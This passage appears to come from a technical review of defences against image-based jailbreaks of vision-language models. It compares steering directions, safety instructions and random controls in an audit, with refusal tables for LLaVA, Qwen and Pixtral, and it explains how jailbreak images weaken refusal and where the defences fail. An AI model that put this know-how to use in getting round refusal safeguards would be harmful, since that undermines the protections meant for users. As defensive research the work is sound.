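| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32–42% | 71% | 66–71% |
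| Qwen2-VL-2B | 21% | 33% | 48% |
| Pixtral-12B | 19–26% | 17–26% | 77–81% |

The plain instruction raised refusal by an average of 7.9 points across the fifteen cells, and the emphatic one by 26.7. On Pixtral, the plain instruction barely changed refusal, while the emphatic one raised it by 52 to 63 points. On Qwen2.5-VL, the plain instruction worked at least as well as the emphatic one. Both LLaVA models refused slightly less often with the plain instruction than with none, although the difference is only one to four prompts per cell.

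The audit's main figure for the instruction is an average recovery of 26.7 points, which matches the result for the emphatic wording. With the plain wording, the instruction would have had a lower average recovery than all three steering methods in the audit, which averaged between 17.1 and 25.9 points. Yin and colleagues don't specify which wording they used to measure accuracy on ordinary questions, so the recovery and accuracy figures may come from different wordings.

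AdaShield's results also depend on how well the prompt's wording suits the model. When Wang, Liu and colleagues told the model only to check the image and to apologise if it found anything harmful, LLaVA's ASR on FigStep was 0.2%, compared with 26.1% for the full prompt. On CogVLM, the shorter prompt gave 24.4% and the full one 0%. A defender therefore has to test the wording on each model, which is also a kind of calibration but takes little effort.

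The models don't seem to obey the instruction to ignore the image literally. The audit kept only jailbreak prompts that the model refused as text. A model that ignored the image should therefore refuse all of them, and it should also do much worse on questions about images. Yet Pixtral's accuracy on English MMBench was 78.4% both with and without the instruction, compared with 38.9% when it had no image. Unless the accuracy test used the plain wording, Pixtral was still using the images while refusing most of the jailbreaks.

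The emphatic instruction may therefore work as a general warning, like AdaShield's, rather than by removing the image's influence. Some of the extra refusals may also not be about safety. The audit detects refusals by checking for refusal phrases at the start of the reply, so it could count "I'm sorry, but I can't see the image" as one. Researchers could test both possibilities with an equally emphatic sentence that has nothing to do with images. The audit compares its vectors with random directions of the same size, but it has no equivalent control for the instruction.

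### Prompting and steering in text models

The largest direct comparison of the two approaches used text models. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work 500 different concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a failure on any one lowers it sharply.

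Prompting averaged 0.894, and adding a difference-of-means vector averaged 0.239. The best steering method, which trains its vector on example answers, reached 0.543. Prompting also improved with model size, from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, but the difference-of-means vector did not. *AxBench* doesn't settle how the steering methods rank against each other. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features and did poorly in *AxBench*, can outperform simple baselines.

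*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) offers a possible reason for prompting's advantage. It treats a prompt as activation steering whose strength varies from token to token, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. The paper proposes imitating prompts by computing a separate steering strength for each activation.

Two findings from *AxBench* probably carry over to VLM defences. First, stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions with every method, which is a reason to limit steering strength, as ASTRA and JRS-Rem do. Second, difference-of-means directions were much better at detecting a concept than at producing it. They detected concepts slightly more accurately than a prompted language model did, so a direction that steers poorly may still be useful for deciding when to intervene.

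The size of prompting's lead is less likely to carry over. It is hard for a single vector to make a model write fluently about a bridge while answering an unrelated question. But the model has already learned to refuse, and a vector that changes the first few words of its answer may be enough to trigger a refusal. Also, nothing in *AxBench* worked against the prompts, whereas a safety prompt has to counteract a jailbreak designed to make the model comply.

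Zeng and colleagues' SafeSteer experiments provide a closer comparison. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, even their unrefined vector stopped more attacks than the safety text they derived it from, although they had tuned the vector's strength on that model.

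## Whether the direction matters or only the size of the change

Every steering defence changes an activation substantially, and a large enough change in any direction might disrupt a jailbreak. If so, the choice of direction would matter little. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, show why researchers have to test this. They took text jailbreaks that had all succeeded against four chat models and subtracted either a direction calibrated on jailbreaks or a random vector of the same length from the models' activations. The random vector cut the success rate from 100% to 57% on Vicuna-7B and to 66% on Vicuna-13B, the language models LLaVA-1.5 is built on.

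The calibrated directions did much better than the random vector, leaving jailbreak success rates of 0 to 14%. Part of the random vector's effect was spurious, because it cut some of Qwen1.5-14B's replies off after a few words and these counted as failed jailbreaks. Without the random vector for comparison, the whole reduction would have looked like evidence for the calibrated directions.

### How the audit separates direction from size

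In their audit, Yin and colleagues make this comparison on five VLMs: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B. For each model, they took prompts from eleven attack settings and kept those the model refused as text. They used half of these to calibrate the directions and the other half, 47 to 65 prompts per cell, to test them.

The main test has four conditions: the prompt as text, the prompt with its jailbreak image, the prompt and image with whole-shift subtraction, and the prompt and image with a matched random control. For the control, the researchers drew a new random direction for every prompt and subtracted a vector in that direction, exactly as long as the one used in whole-shift subtraction. They counted a prompt as refused if a stock refusal phrase appeared at the first generation step.

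This scoring makes the control stricter in one respect than Ball and colleagues'. A garbled reply lowers an attack success rate because it isn't a harmful answer, but it doesn't raise a refusal rate because it contains no refusal phrase.

LLaVA-1.5-7B refused all 63 test prompts as text but only 10 (0.159) with the image. At layer 16, whole-shift subtraction raised this to 39 (0.619), while the random control left it at 10. The cosine similarity to the text-only prompt's scores across all possible first tokens was 0.823 with the image, 0.886 after whole-shift subtraction and 0.814 after the random control.

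The next table gives the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, for all fifteen cells. The first figure in each entry is for whole-shift subtraction and the second is for the random control.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.2 / −1.5 | 46.0 / 0 | 69.2 / 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.2 / 1.5 | 28.0 / 2.0 | 53.8 / 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3 / 3.1 | 23.1 / −3.1 | 61.5 / 0 |
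| Qwen2-VL-2B | 6.2 / 0 | 52.1 / 0 | 79.2 / −2.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 29.2 / 1.5 | 68.8 / −8.3 | 70.2 / 0 |

The random control never raised refusal by more than 3.1 points, which is two prompts out of 65. For each cell, Yin and colleagues calculated the difference between the two edits prompt by prompt, with a 95% confidence interval. The interval lay entirely above zero in 13 of the 15 cells. One or two of the 15 tests could pass by luck, so they also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for each test stricter as the number of tests grows. The difference remained significant in 11 cells.

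Whole-shift subtraction passes the stricter test at the middle and late layers of every model. The four cells that fail are all at early layers, and even there it beat the control by 4.6 to 9.2 points. The result also largely holds when a language model judges the replies, with whole-shift subtraction still beating the control in 13 cells, though by much less.

### What a random direction can't rule out

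The random-direction control shows that a change of this length is not enough by itself. It doesn't show that the average image-induced shift is the only direction that works, or even an especially good one. In thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to that shift, so the control provides little evidence about directions partly aligned with it.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much this matters. They steered a text model, Qwen3-14B, along a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, and along 960 other directions. They didn't give the pushes equal length, because a model can be very sensitive to a change in one direction and hardly react to the same change in another. For a small push of length c along a unit vector v, the disturbance to the model's output is roughly

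κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

Here κ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities for the next tokens have moved, and F is a matrix that describes how sensitive those probabilities are to changes in each direction. The same c can therefore give a different κ in different directions. Luo and colleagues adjusted c for each direction until κ was about the same on a set of neutral prompts.

At equal disturbance, random directions produced on average 26.5% of the calibrated direction's effect, while directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the calibrated one produced 73%. These results cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, but they suggest that a direction can have a much larger effect than random directions even when many others would work nearly as well. Joad and colleagues similarly found that quite different refusal directions had almost the same effect.

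The random control in Yin and colleagues' audit may also have been too weak. It barely changed the cosine similarity between the model's first-token scores and the text-only ones, although it could have altered the scores in ways this measure misses. A control that disturbs the output as much as the defence does would be a harder test. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran such a control on four text models, along with random directions of equal length and directions calibrated on shuffled labels. Directions calibrated on the true labels clearly beat all three, so a stronger control probably wouldn't overturn the audit's result, but it could narrow the gap between the defence and the control.

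Shuffling is a less obvious control for VLMs. Luo and colleagues made one set of control directions by randomly reversing the sign of each prompt pair's difference before averaging. A quarter of these directions still had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, and the four that matched or exceeded its effect all had cosines above 0.8. Image-induced shifts point broadly the same way, so reversing some of them mostly gives a shorter or reversed version of the same average. A defender using this control would need to report how closely each shuffled direction aligns with the real one.

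### Why late layers and stronger edits do better

In every model, whole-shift subtraction gains more at the late layer (54 to 79 points) than at the early one (6 to 29 points).

One likely reason is that later layers can undo an early edit. They still attend to the image, so they can shift the last token's activation again after the correction. This would also explain why CMRM had to correct nearly every layer. The scoring may also favour late edits, because the audit covers only the start of the reply, where a change close to the output has its most direct effect.

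The late edits may also be stronger. Activations differ in length between layers and models, so Raj expresses the strength of a push relative to them:

η = |α| m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of an activation at that layer. Yin and colleagues match the length of the control within each cell but don't give this ratio, so their layers may differ in effective strength as well as in depth. Size alone can't account for the gain, though, since random changes of the same length at the same late layers did almost nothing.

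The strength of the change clearly matters once the direction is fixed. Yin and colleagues varied the multiplier α on 40 prompts at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and refusal kept rising up to α = 2, without the plateau they describe.

The sweep also makes it possible to check whether whole-shift subtraction works by returning the activation to its text-only state. At this layer, the shift caused by a jailbreak image has an average cosine of 0.62 with the direction being subtracted, so only about 62% of its length lies along that direction. If the subtracted vector is α times as long as the shift, the remaining distance from the text-only activation, as a share of the original distance, is

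√(1 + α² − 2α × 0.62)

The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Strength α | Refusal rate | Estimated distance from text-only activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 10.0% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 17.5% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 32.5% | 0.87 |
| 1.25 | 42.5% | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 57.5% | 1.18 |
| 2 | 72.5% | 1.59 |

The activation is closest to its text-only state at a strength of about 0.6, where refusal has hardly risen. At strength 2, it is further from that state than before the edit, yet the model refuses 29 of the 40 prompts. These distances are estimates. They use an average cosine, and the audit sets the length of the edit from the prompt's shift with a benign image, which may be shorter than its shift with a jailbreak image. But even if the jailbreak shift were one and a half times as long, the activation at strength 2 would be no closer to the text-only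 state than before the edit.

Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from pushing the activation past its text-only position, in a direction that favours refusal, which is a different mechanism from the one that motivates the method. This overshoot fits Liu and colleagues' results, in which CMRM made some models safer than they were on text alone. It also means that a stronger edit could make a model refuse harmless requests, which the sweep didn't test because it included none.

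The sweep has no random control above strength 1 either. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, random pushes did nothing at moderate sizes, but one of three random directions broke down many of the model's refusals when the push was longer than the activation. Random pushes that large can evidently change a model's behaviour, so the results at high strengths need their own random control.

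### Whether jailbreak images push further or elsewhere

Yin and colleagues also attribute the difference between jailbreak and benign images to the size of the shift. The average shifts for jailbreak and benign images pointed in much the same direction, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.99 across the fifteen cells, and every prompt's shift had a positive cosine with the average. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the jailbreak images caused longer shifts. Yin and colleagues conclude that the shared direction reflects the presence of an image, and that distance along it separates jailbreaks from benign images.

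Other results support the first half of this conclusion. Wei and colleagues found that adding a blank image to harmful HADES prompts raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate (ASR) by 28 points, so the presence of an image has a large effect whatever the image shows. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) studies Qwen3-VL-8B when it calls a tool that returns an image. A safety direction calibrated on the normal images still worked when the researchers replaced those images with black, white or noise images or unrelated photographs. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.914 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

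The second half is harder to accept, because two shifts with a high cosine can still differ in the way that matters for refusal. Suppose the average benign shift is (1, 0) and the average jailbreak shift is (0.95, 0.31). Both have a length of about 1, and their cosine is 0.95, as at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. If the direction that controls compliance is (0, 1), its cosine is 0 with the benign shift and 0.31 with the jailbreak shift.

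These numbers are close to the cosines that Wei and colleagues found with their jailbreak direction, which were typically above 0.3 for harmful prompts that the model answered and below 0.1 for benign ones. A cosine doesn't depend on length, so this is a difference in direction.

Wei and colleagues also found that the difference depends on the image's content. They added varying amounts of noise to harmful pictures from HADES, up to pure noise. The more of the picture was visible, the larger the cosine with the jailbreak direction and the higher the ASR. In another test, they paired each harmful prompt with five generated pictures and ranked the pictures by how closely they matched the text. Closer matches produced larger shifts along the jailbreak direction and more harmful answers. Content could also affect distance along Yin and colleagues' shared direction, but these findings don't fit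 the idea that an image matters only because it is present.

The detection probes in the audit are a more direct test. Yin and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from an activation whether the attached image was benign or a jailbreak. The average AUC was 0.99 when the input was the whole activation, but 0.66 when it was only the activation's extent along the shared direction. In two cells the direction-only AUC was below 0.5, meaning that jailbreak images tended to have lower values along the direction than benign ones.

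Yin and colleagues place the signal along the shared direction because the activation's component in that direction did better than the length of the rest of the activation in 12 of the 15 cells. The length averaged 0.59. But a length contains no information about where a vector points, so it is a poor summary of thousands of other dimensions. A full probe is a fairer comparison, and its AUC barely changed when the shared direction was projected out. Nearly everything a classifier needs to distinguish the two kinds of image is therefore available outside the shared direction.

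The full probes may be detecting something other than harm, such as the typed words or unusual layouts in many jailbreak images. AUCs at or near 1 in most early layers are consistent with this. The probes show that the activations contain enough information to identify a jailbreak image, but not that this information affects whether the model refuses.

Distance along the shared direction carries some of the signal, and at Pixtral's early layer it carries almost all that is needed, with an AUC of 0.99. But it is a poor predictor of where whole-shift subtraction works. Subtraction raised refusal by 29 points at that layer, compared with 69 points at the late layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the AUC was only 0.45.

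Projecting onto a different direction can make a single number more informative. Wei and colleagues projected activations onto their jailbreak direction and used the result to distinguish harmful prompts that the model answered from those it refused, with an AUC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.66, because they were predicting the model's behaviour, not the type of image. But predicting behaviour is closer to what a defender needs, because a jailbreak image that the model already refuses needs no correction.

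### Editing only when the shift is large

If jailbreak images cause longer shifts, a defender could leave prompts with short shifts alone. Yin and colleagues tested a gate that applies whole-shift subtraction only when the prompt's shift is longer than the calibration set's median. The average refusal recovery was 21.6 points with the gate and 21.9 without it. Both are much lower than the gains in the earlier table because they come from a second run of the audit, in which recoveries were generally smaller.

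The gate may have reduced recovery by more than 0.3 points. Yin and colleagues describe both the gated and ungated figures as averages over the nine LLaVA and Pixtral cells, but the ungated figure, 21.9, is the average over all fifteen cells. Their ungated results for the nine cells average 26.9, so if the gated figure does cover only those nine, the gate reduced recovery by about five points.

The gate will still edit about half of all benign prompts similar to the calibration images, because those images are benign and the threshold is their median shift. Yin and colleagues don't report how often the gate acted on harmless prompts or whether it improved accuracy. The defender also still needs the extra text-only pass to measure the shift.

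JRS-Rem's gate uses the shift's direction instead of its length, acting only when the cosine with the jailbreak direction is above 0.2. When Wei and colleagues lowered this threshold on LLaVA-1.5-7B, they stopped few additional attacks, and ScienceQA accuracy began to fall slightly. A gate based on direction is probably better for models whose benign and jailbreak shifts have similar lengths, but the audit doesn't include one.

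## Which method does best on which model

A calibrated direction can clearly beat a random one, but a defender must still choose between several calibrated directions or use an instruction instead. Yin and colleagues compared five candidates on the same prompts and models, and the best one varied by model. Two of the five share names with published methods but work differently, so the results can't be used to rank those methods.

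### The audit's five candidates

Three of the candidates are steering defences. For each prompt, they subtract vectors of equal length, so they differ only in direction. The random control uses a vector of the same length. The instruction changes the prompt instead of subtracting a vector.

| Candidate | Label in the audit | Source of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-shift subtraction | ABL_POS | Average shift from text alone to text with a benign image |
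| Text-only refusal direction | CMRM-like | Difference between average activations of refused and answered text prompts |
| Attack residual | ShiftDC-like | Average shift from jailbreak images minus average shift from benign images |
| Ignore-the-image instruction | IGNORE_INSTR | None |
| Matched random control | RANDOM_CTRL | A new random direction for every prompt |

Whole-shift subtraction is the method in this table most similar to CMRM. The "CMRM-like" candidate is more similar to ShiftDC than to CMRM, since ShiftDC's safety direction also comes from two groups of text prompts.

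Yin and colleagues leave unclear which way the text-only refusal direction points. It presumably points from refused prompts to answered ones, because subtracting it strengthened refusal. They also leave unclear whether the answered prompts were harmful requests that the model failed to refuse or ordinary questions. If they were ordinary questions, the direction would also separate harmful from harmless content.

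The "ShiftDC-like" candidate differs from ShiftDC in both its direction and the size of its edit. Its direction comes from subtracting one average shift from the other, which largely cancels the text-only activations and leaves a contrast between jailbreak and benign images, much like the one used for ASTRA's vector. In ShiftDC, Zou and colleagues remove only as much of their text-based direction as the prompt's own shift contains.

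The audit's edit is as long as the whole shift, although the residual itself is much shorter. At the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average shifts for benign and jailbreak images have a cosine of 0.95. If they were equally long, the difference between them would be

√(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

times as long as either. The edit would then be about three times as long as the difference it is based on. Jailbreak shifts are longer than benign ones at this layer, which lowers that ratio, but the edit probably still overshoots.

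Yin and colleagues say they reproduced the published directions without "CMRM's contrastive classifier and ShiftDC's decomposition optimisation", but neither method has such a component. Liu and colleagues say CMRM requires no additional training, and ShiftDC's decomposition is a single projection formula. The audit therefore leaves out most of each method's calculation, including CMRM's corrections at every layer.

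Yin and colleagues also exclude VLM-Guard from their audit because, they say, its inventors released neither the weights of its "trained discriminator" nor the training data. But the method in *VLM-GUARD* uses only a simple gate and directions calculated from pairs of questions, with no trained discriminator. They may have confused it with *VLMGuard* (2024), a different method that fits their description because it trains a classifier to detect malicious prompts. They could have recalculated VLM-Guard's directions for each model, as they did for the other candidates.

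### Refusal recovery by model

Refusal recovery is the refusal rate on jailbreak prompts with a defence minus the rate without it. The table shows each model's average over three layers, in percentage points. The instruction column uses the emphatic wording.

| Model | Whole-shift subtraction | Attack residual | Text-only refusal direction | Emphatic instruction | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
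| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 | 30 | 6 | 8 | −3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13 | 28 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 9 | 10 | 32 | −3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13 | 44 | 19 | 27 | 0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 47 | 18 | 36 | 57 | −3 |

The attack residual performs best on both LLaVA models and Qwen2-VL, and the emphatic instruction performs best on Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. Whole-shift subtraction isn't best on any model, though it would be best on Pixtral if the plain instruction replaced the emphatic one. These rankings come from the audit's second run because Yin and colleagues give no first-run figures for the other steering candidates.

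The model had refused every test prompt when it was given as text, so a perfect defence would restore every refusal. The leading defence restores just over a third of the lost refusals on the LLaVA models, half on Qwen2.5-VL, 56% on Qwen2-VL and 73% on Pixtral.

Averaging over three layers puts steering at a disadvantage, because a defender would choose the layer that works best. The next table gives each candidate's highest refusal rate, in percent, across the model's three cells. Taking the best of three results slightly overstates every candidate's refusal rate.

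| Model | No defence | Whole-shift subtraction | Attack residual | Text-only refusal direction | Emphatic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16–19 | 52 | 71 | 34 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22 | 37 | 77 | 48 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32–42 | 65 | 51 | 46 | 71 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 21 | 44 | 90 | 52 | 48 |
| Pixtral-12B | 19–26 | 79 | 53 | 77 | 81 |

The same candidates lead, but by different margins. The attack residual's advantage grows, most on LLaVA-1.5-13B, where its refusal rate is twice that of whole-shift subtraction. The emphatic instruction's advantage over whole-shift subtraction nearly disappears. On the prompts used at Qwen2.5-VL's late layer, the instruction produced 43 refusals out of 65, compared with 42 for whole-shift subtraction. At Pixtral's middle layer, the counts were 39 and 38 out of 48.

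The best direction also depends on the kind of attack. These are the refusal rates, in percent, on the four benchmarks across all fifteen cells.

| Benchmark | No defence | Whole-shift subtraction | Attack residual | Text-only refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 41 | 66 | 73 | 56 |
| HADES | 31 | 52 | 60 | 50 |
| JailBreakV | 44 | 70 | 63 | 62 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 5 | 22 | 28 | 19 |

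The attack residual does best on the three benchmarks whose images carry or reinforce the harmful content. Whole-shift subtraction does best on JailBreakV, where most of the jailbreaks are in the text and the presence of an image matters more than its content. The models still answered more than 70% of the requests in MM-SafetyBench, whichever of these directions was used.

The attack residual had an advantage in this test because Yin and colleagues split each attack type between calibration and testing, so its direction came from the same kinds of jailbreak image it was tested on. Whole-shift subtraction used only benign images. ASTRA's weak results against unfamiliar attacks suggest that the attack residual could lose some of its lead against a new kind of jailbreak.

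### The Pareto front

A defence that restores more refusals may also reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary questions. Yin and colleagues measure this utility loss as the accuracy without the defence minus the accuracy with it, using 98 multiple-choice questions from the Chinese-culture part of MMBench. Each question is worth about one percentage point, and they treat differences below about two points as noise.

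They combine the two measures with a Pareto front, calculated separately for each cell. A candidate is on the front unless another has higher refusal recovery and no greater utility loss. One example is the late layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the model answered 42 questions correctly without a defence.

| Candidate | Refusal recovery, points | Correct answers out of 98 | Utility loss, points | On the front |
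|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack residual | 52.3 | 39 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Whole-shift subtraction | 33.8 | 41 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Text-only refusal direction | 15.4 | 41 | 1.0 | No |
| Emphatic instruction | 9.2 | 41 | 1.0 | No |
| Random control | −3.1 | 41 | 1.0 | No |

The attack residual is on the front because it restores the most refusals. Whole-shift subtraction is also on the front because it restores the second most and has a lower utility loss than the attack residual. The other three methods are not on the front because they have the same loss as whole-shift subtraction and restore fewer refusals. Whole-shift subtraction's place depends on a difference of two questions out of 98. If the attack residual's utility loss had been one question instead of three, it would have been alone on the front.

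The next table counts how many of each model's three cells have each candidate on the front.

| Model | Whole-shift subtraction | Attack residual | Text-only refusal direction | Instruction | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
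| Total, out of 15 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

A candidate can be on the Pareto front and still be a poor defence. At Pixtral's middle layer, the random control is on the front because the model happened to answer three more questions correctly, even though refusal fell from 18.8% to 10.4%. Yin and colleagues call every candidate on the front "Pareto-dominant", a term that normally means beating the alternatives on both measures.

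The instruction's total is nine with the emphatic wording but five with the plain wording, which is lower than the totals for both whole-shift subtraction and the attack residual.

The counts also give every cell equal weight, however little a defence achieves there. On the LLaVA models, whole-shift subtraction and the attack residual tie on this count, with four cells each. Two of whole-shift subtraction's cells are at early layers, where it restored only 8 and 12 points of refusal. The attack residual's cells are all at middle and late layers, where it restored 28 to 55 points and beat whole-shift subtraction on recovery every time.

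### The recommendations and the case for whole-shift subtraction

Yin and colleagues recommend a different choice for different models:

- on LLaVA-1.5, either whole-shift subtraction or the attack residual;
- on Qwen2.5-VL, the instruction;
- on Qwen2-VL-2B, the attack residual;
- on Pixtral-12B, whole-shift subtraction.

The recommendation to use an instruction on Qwen2.5-VL is well supported. Both wordings restored more refusals than any steering candidate at every layer, with no measured loss of utility on the 98 questions, and an instruction needs no access to activations. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the attack residual is clearly best at the middle and late layers, with refusal rates of 79% and 90% and a utility loss of at most one point. At the early layer it reached only 27%, compared with 48% for the emphatic instruction, so the recommendation to use it holds only if the defender picks a suitable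 layer.

On LLaVA-1.5, the attack residual has much higher recovery at middle and late layers, so it is the better choice for a defender who can accept a small loss of accuracy. Its largest measured loss there was 3.1 points, compared with 1.0 for whole-shift subtraction. Whole-shift subtraction is easier to calibrate because it requires no jailbreak images.

The recommendation for Pixtral depends almost entirely on utility. The emphatic instruction restored more refusals at every layer but lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, or four questions, while whole-shift subtraction raised it slightly. Yin and colleagues also tested accuracy on 190 English MMBench questions. There, the instruction did not lower Pixtral's accuracy, and whole-shift subtraction lowered it by between 0 and 2.6 points. On that test, whole-shift subtraction would no longer be on the front in any of the three Pixtral cells,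 if the accuracy figures are for the emphatic wording.

Whole-shift subtraction's low utility loss can hardly make up for its weaker recovery, which is about 9 to 32 points lower than the attack residual's on the LLaVA models and Qwen2-VL. On the Chinese-culture questions, it lost an average of 0.1 points, compared with 0.6 for the attack residual and 1.4 for the instruction. On the English questions, it lost 0.2, while the other two lost practically nothing. The text-only refusal direction has exactly the same accuracy as whole-shift subtraction in every cell of Yin and colleagues' table. This match is hard to explain, and it contradicts their description of whole-shift subtraction as the only candidate that stays within the noise in every model family.

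### Later tests, including newer models

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the audit's five-way comparison. In *SteerProbe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with versions of three published methods: dataset-level CMRM, NullSteer and L2S, which trains a small network to predict a separate steering vector for each input. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled harmful, first on MM-SafetyBench and then on jailbreaks built from HADES.

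| Model | No defence | CMRM | NullSteer | L2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 20.8 / 57 | 0.6 / 14 | 5.4 / 7 | 3.6 / 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.6 / 5 | 0 / 9 | 2.4 / 3 | 3.6 / 7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28.0 / 21 | 25.6 / 19 | 7.7 / 10 | 3.0 / 1 |

The best method depends on the model. L2S does best on LLaVA-1.5-13B with both sets of prompts, MM-SafetyBench and HADES. On the two Qwen models, CMRM does best on MM-SafetyBench and NullSteer does best on HADES. Qwen3-VL-8B gave few harmful responses even without a defence, and on HADES it gave slightly more with CMRM or L2S.

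CMRM's results vary the most from model to model. On MM-SafetyBench, it nearly eliminated Qwen2-VL-7B's harmful answers but barely helped LLaVA-1.5-13B, although it worked well on LLaVA-1.5-13B in Liu and colleagues' tests. The harm in their requests was in the text, which may be easier for CMRM, but this can't explain why it worked so well on Qwen2-VL, which was given the same image-based prompts as LLaVA. The implementations may also differ. Zhang and colleagues used a multiplier of 6 on Qwen2-VL, while Liu and colleagues recommend about 1.

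On 200 questions about real-world photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B answered 54.0% correctly without a defence, 55.0% with CMRM and 50.5% with L2S. A defender who wants to protect this model's accuracy therefore has some reason to prefer CMRM, even on prompts where L2S stops slightly more attacks.

Directions from text can also work on newer models. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) took directions from unsafe text and added them to the activations for risky combinations of image and text in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Many of these directions made the models more likely to refuse, but generally on harmless image questions too. The effect was much larger on risky inputs than on harmless ones only at certain layers, such as layer 16 in Qwen3-VL and layer 15 in Gemma. The audit's text-only refusal direction had the lowest average recovery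 of its three steering candidates, but Yin and colleagues tested only three layers per model and may have missed the layers where such a direction is most useful.

The models also differ in how much refusal an image removes. *MMAligner* (2026) reports refusal rates on unsafe requests with images of 0.6% for LLaVA and 4.0% for LLaVA-NeXT, but nearly 50% for Qwen2.5-VL, so a defence has far more refusal to restore on the two LLaVA models.

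On some models, an image may not weaken refusal. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that attaching an image unrelated to the request lowered Pixtral-12B's refusal rate by 33 points but raised Qwen3-VL-8B's. Whole-shift subtraction assumes that the shift an image causes works against refusal. On Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the shift caused by an unrelated image could therefore make the model comply more often.

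## Why the same method behaves differently in different models

Yin and colleagues recommend choosing a defence by decoder family, the line of language models a VLM is built on. Their audit can't isolate the decoder's effect, because its five models differ in several ways at once.

| Model | Decoder | Vectors per image | Candidate that restored the most refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | 576 | Attack residual |
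| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna-13B | 576 | Attack residual |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5 | Varies with image size | Plain instruction |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2 | Varies with image size | Attack residual |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral NeMo | Varies with image size | Emphatic instruction |

The count of four families treats Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL as separate, so LLaVA-1.5 is the only family with two models. Those two models have the same best candidate, which fits the recommendation. The two Qwen models are also closely related, but their best candidates differ.

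### A direction from one model fails in another

Subtracting one model's vector from another model's activation requires both to have the same length. Only LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B do, with 5,120 numbers each. Yin and colleagues calibrated whole-shift subtraction on each model and tried both directions on both models, using 20 jailbreak prompts at each of three layers. The table gives the number of refusals out of 20 and the cosine between the two directions.

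| Model defended | Layer | No defence | Its own direction | The other model's direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 10 | 6 | 18 | 3 | 0.008 |
| Pixtral-12B | 20 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 0.020 |
| Pixtral-12B | 30 | 3 | 14 | 0 | 0.035 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0.007 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0.020 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 30 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 0.038 |

LLaVA's direction gave Pixtral no protection at any layer. The reverse test, applying Pixtral's direction to LLaVA, is much less informative because even LLaVA's own direction added only one to three refusals, which left little benefit to reproduce.

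The cosine between two models' directions for weakening refusal would be close to zero even if both models refused in exactly the same way, because the numbers in an activation have no fixed order or meaning. Suppose the direction is (1, 0, 0) in one model. A second model could do the same calculations but store that information in the third position, so its direction would be (0, 0, 1) and the cosine between them would be 0. Cosines near zero are therefore not enough to support Yin and colleagues' conclusion that the direction is specific to an architecture.

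The same argument applies to any rotation of the activation space. Let Q be a rotation matrix, and replace every activation h with Qh. The model's output stays the same if we also adjust each matrix that reads from the residual stream or writes to it:

W(read) → W(read) Qᵀ

W(write) → Q W(write)

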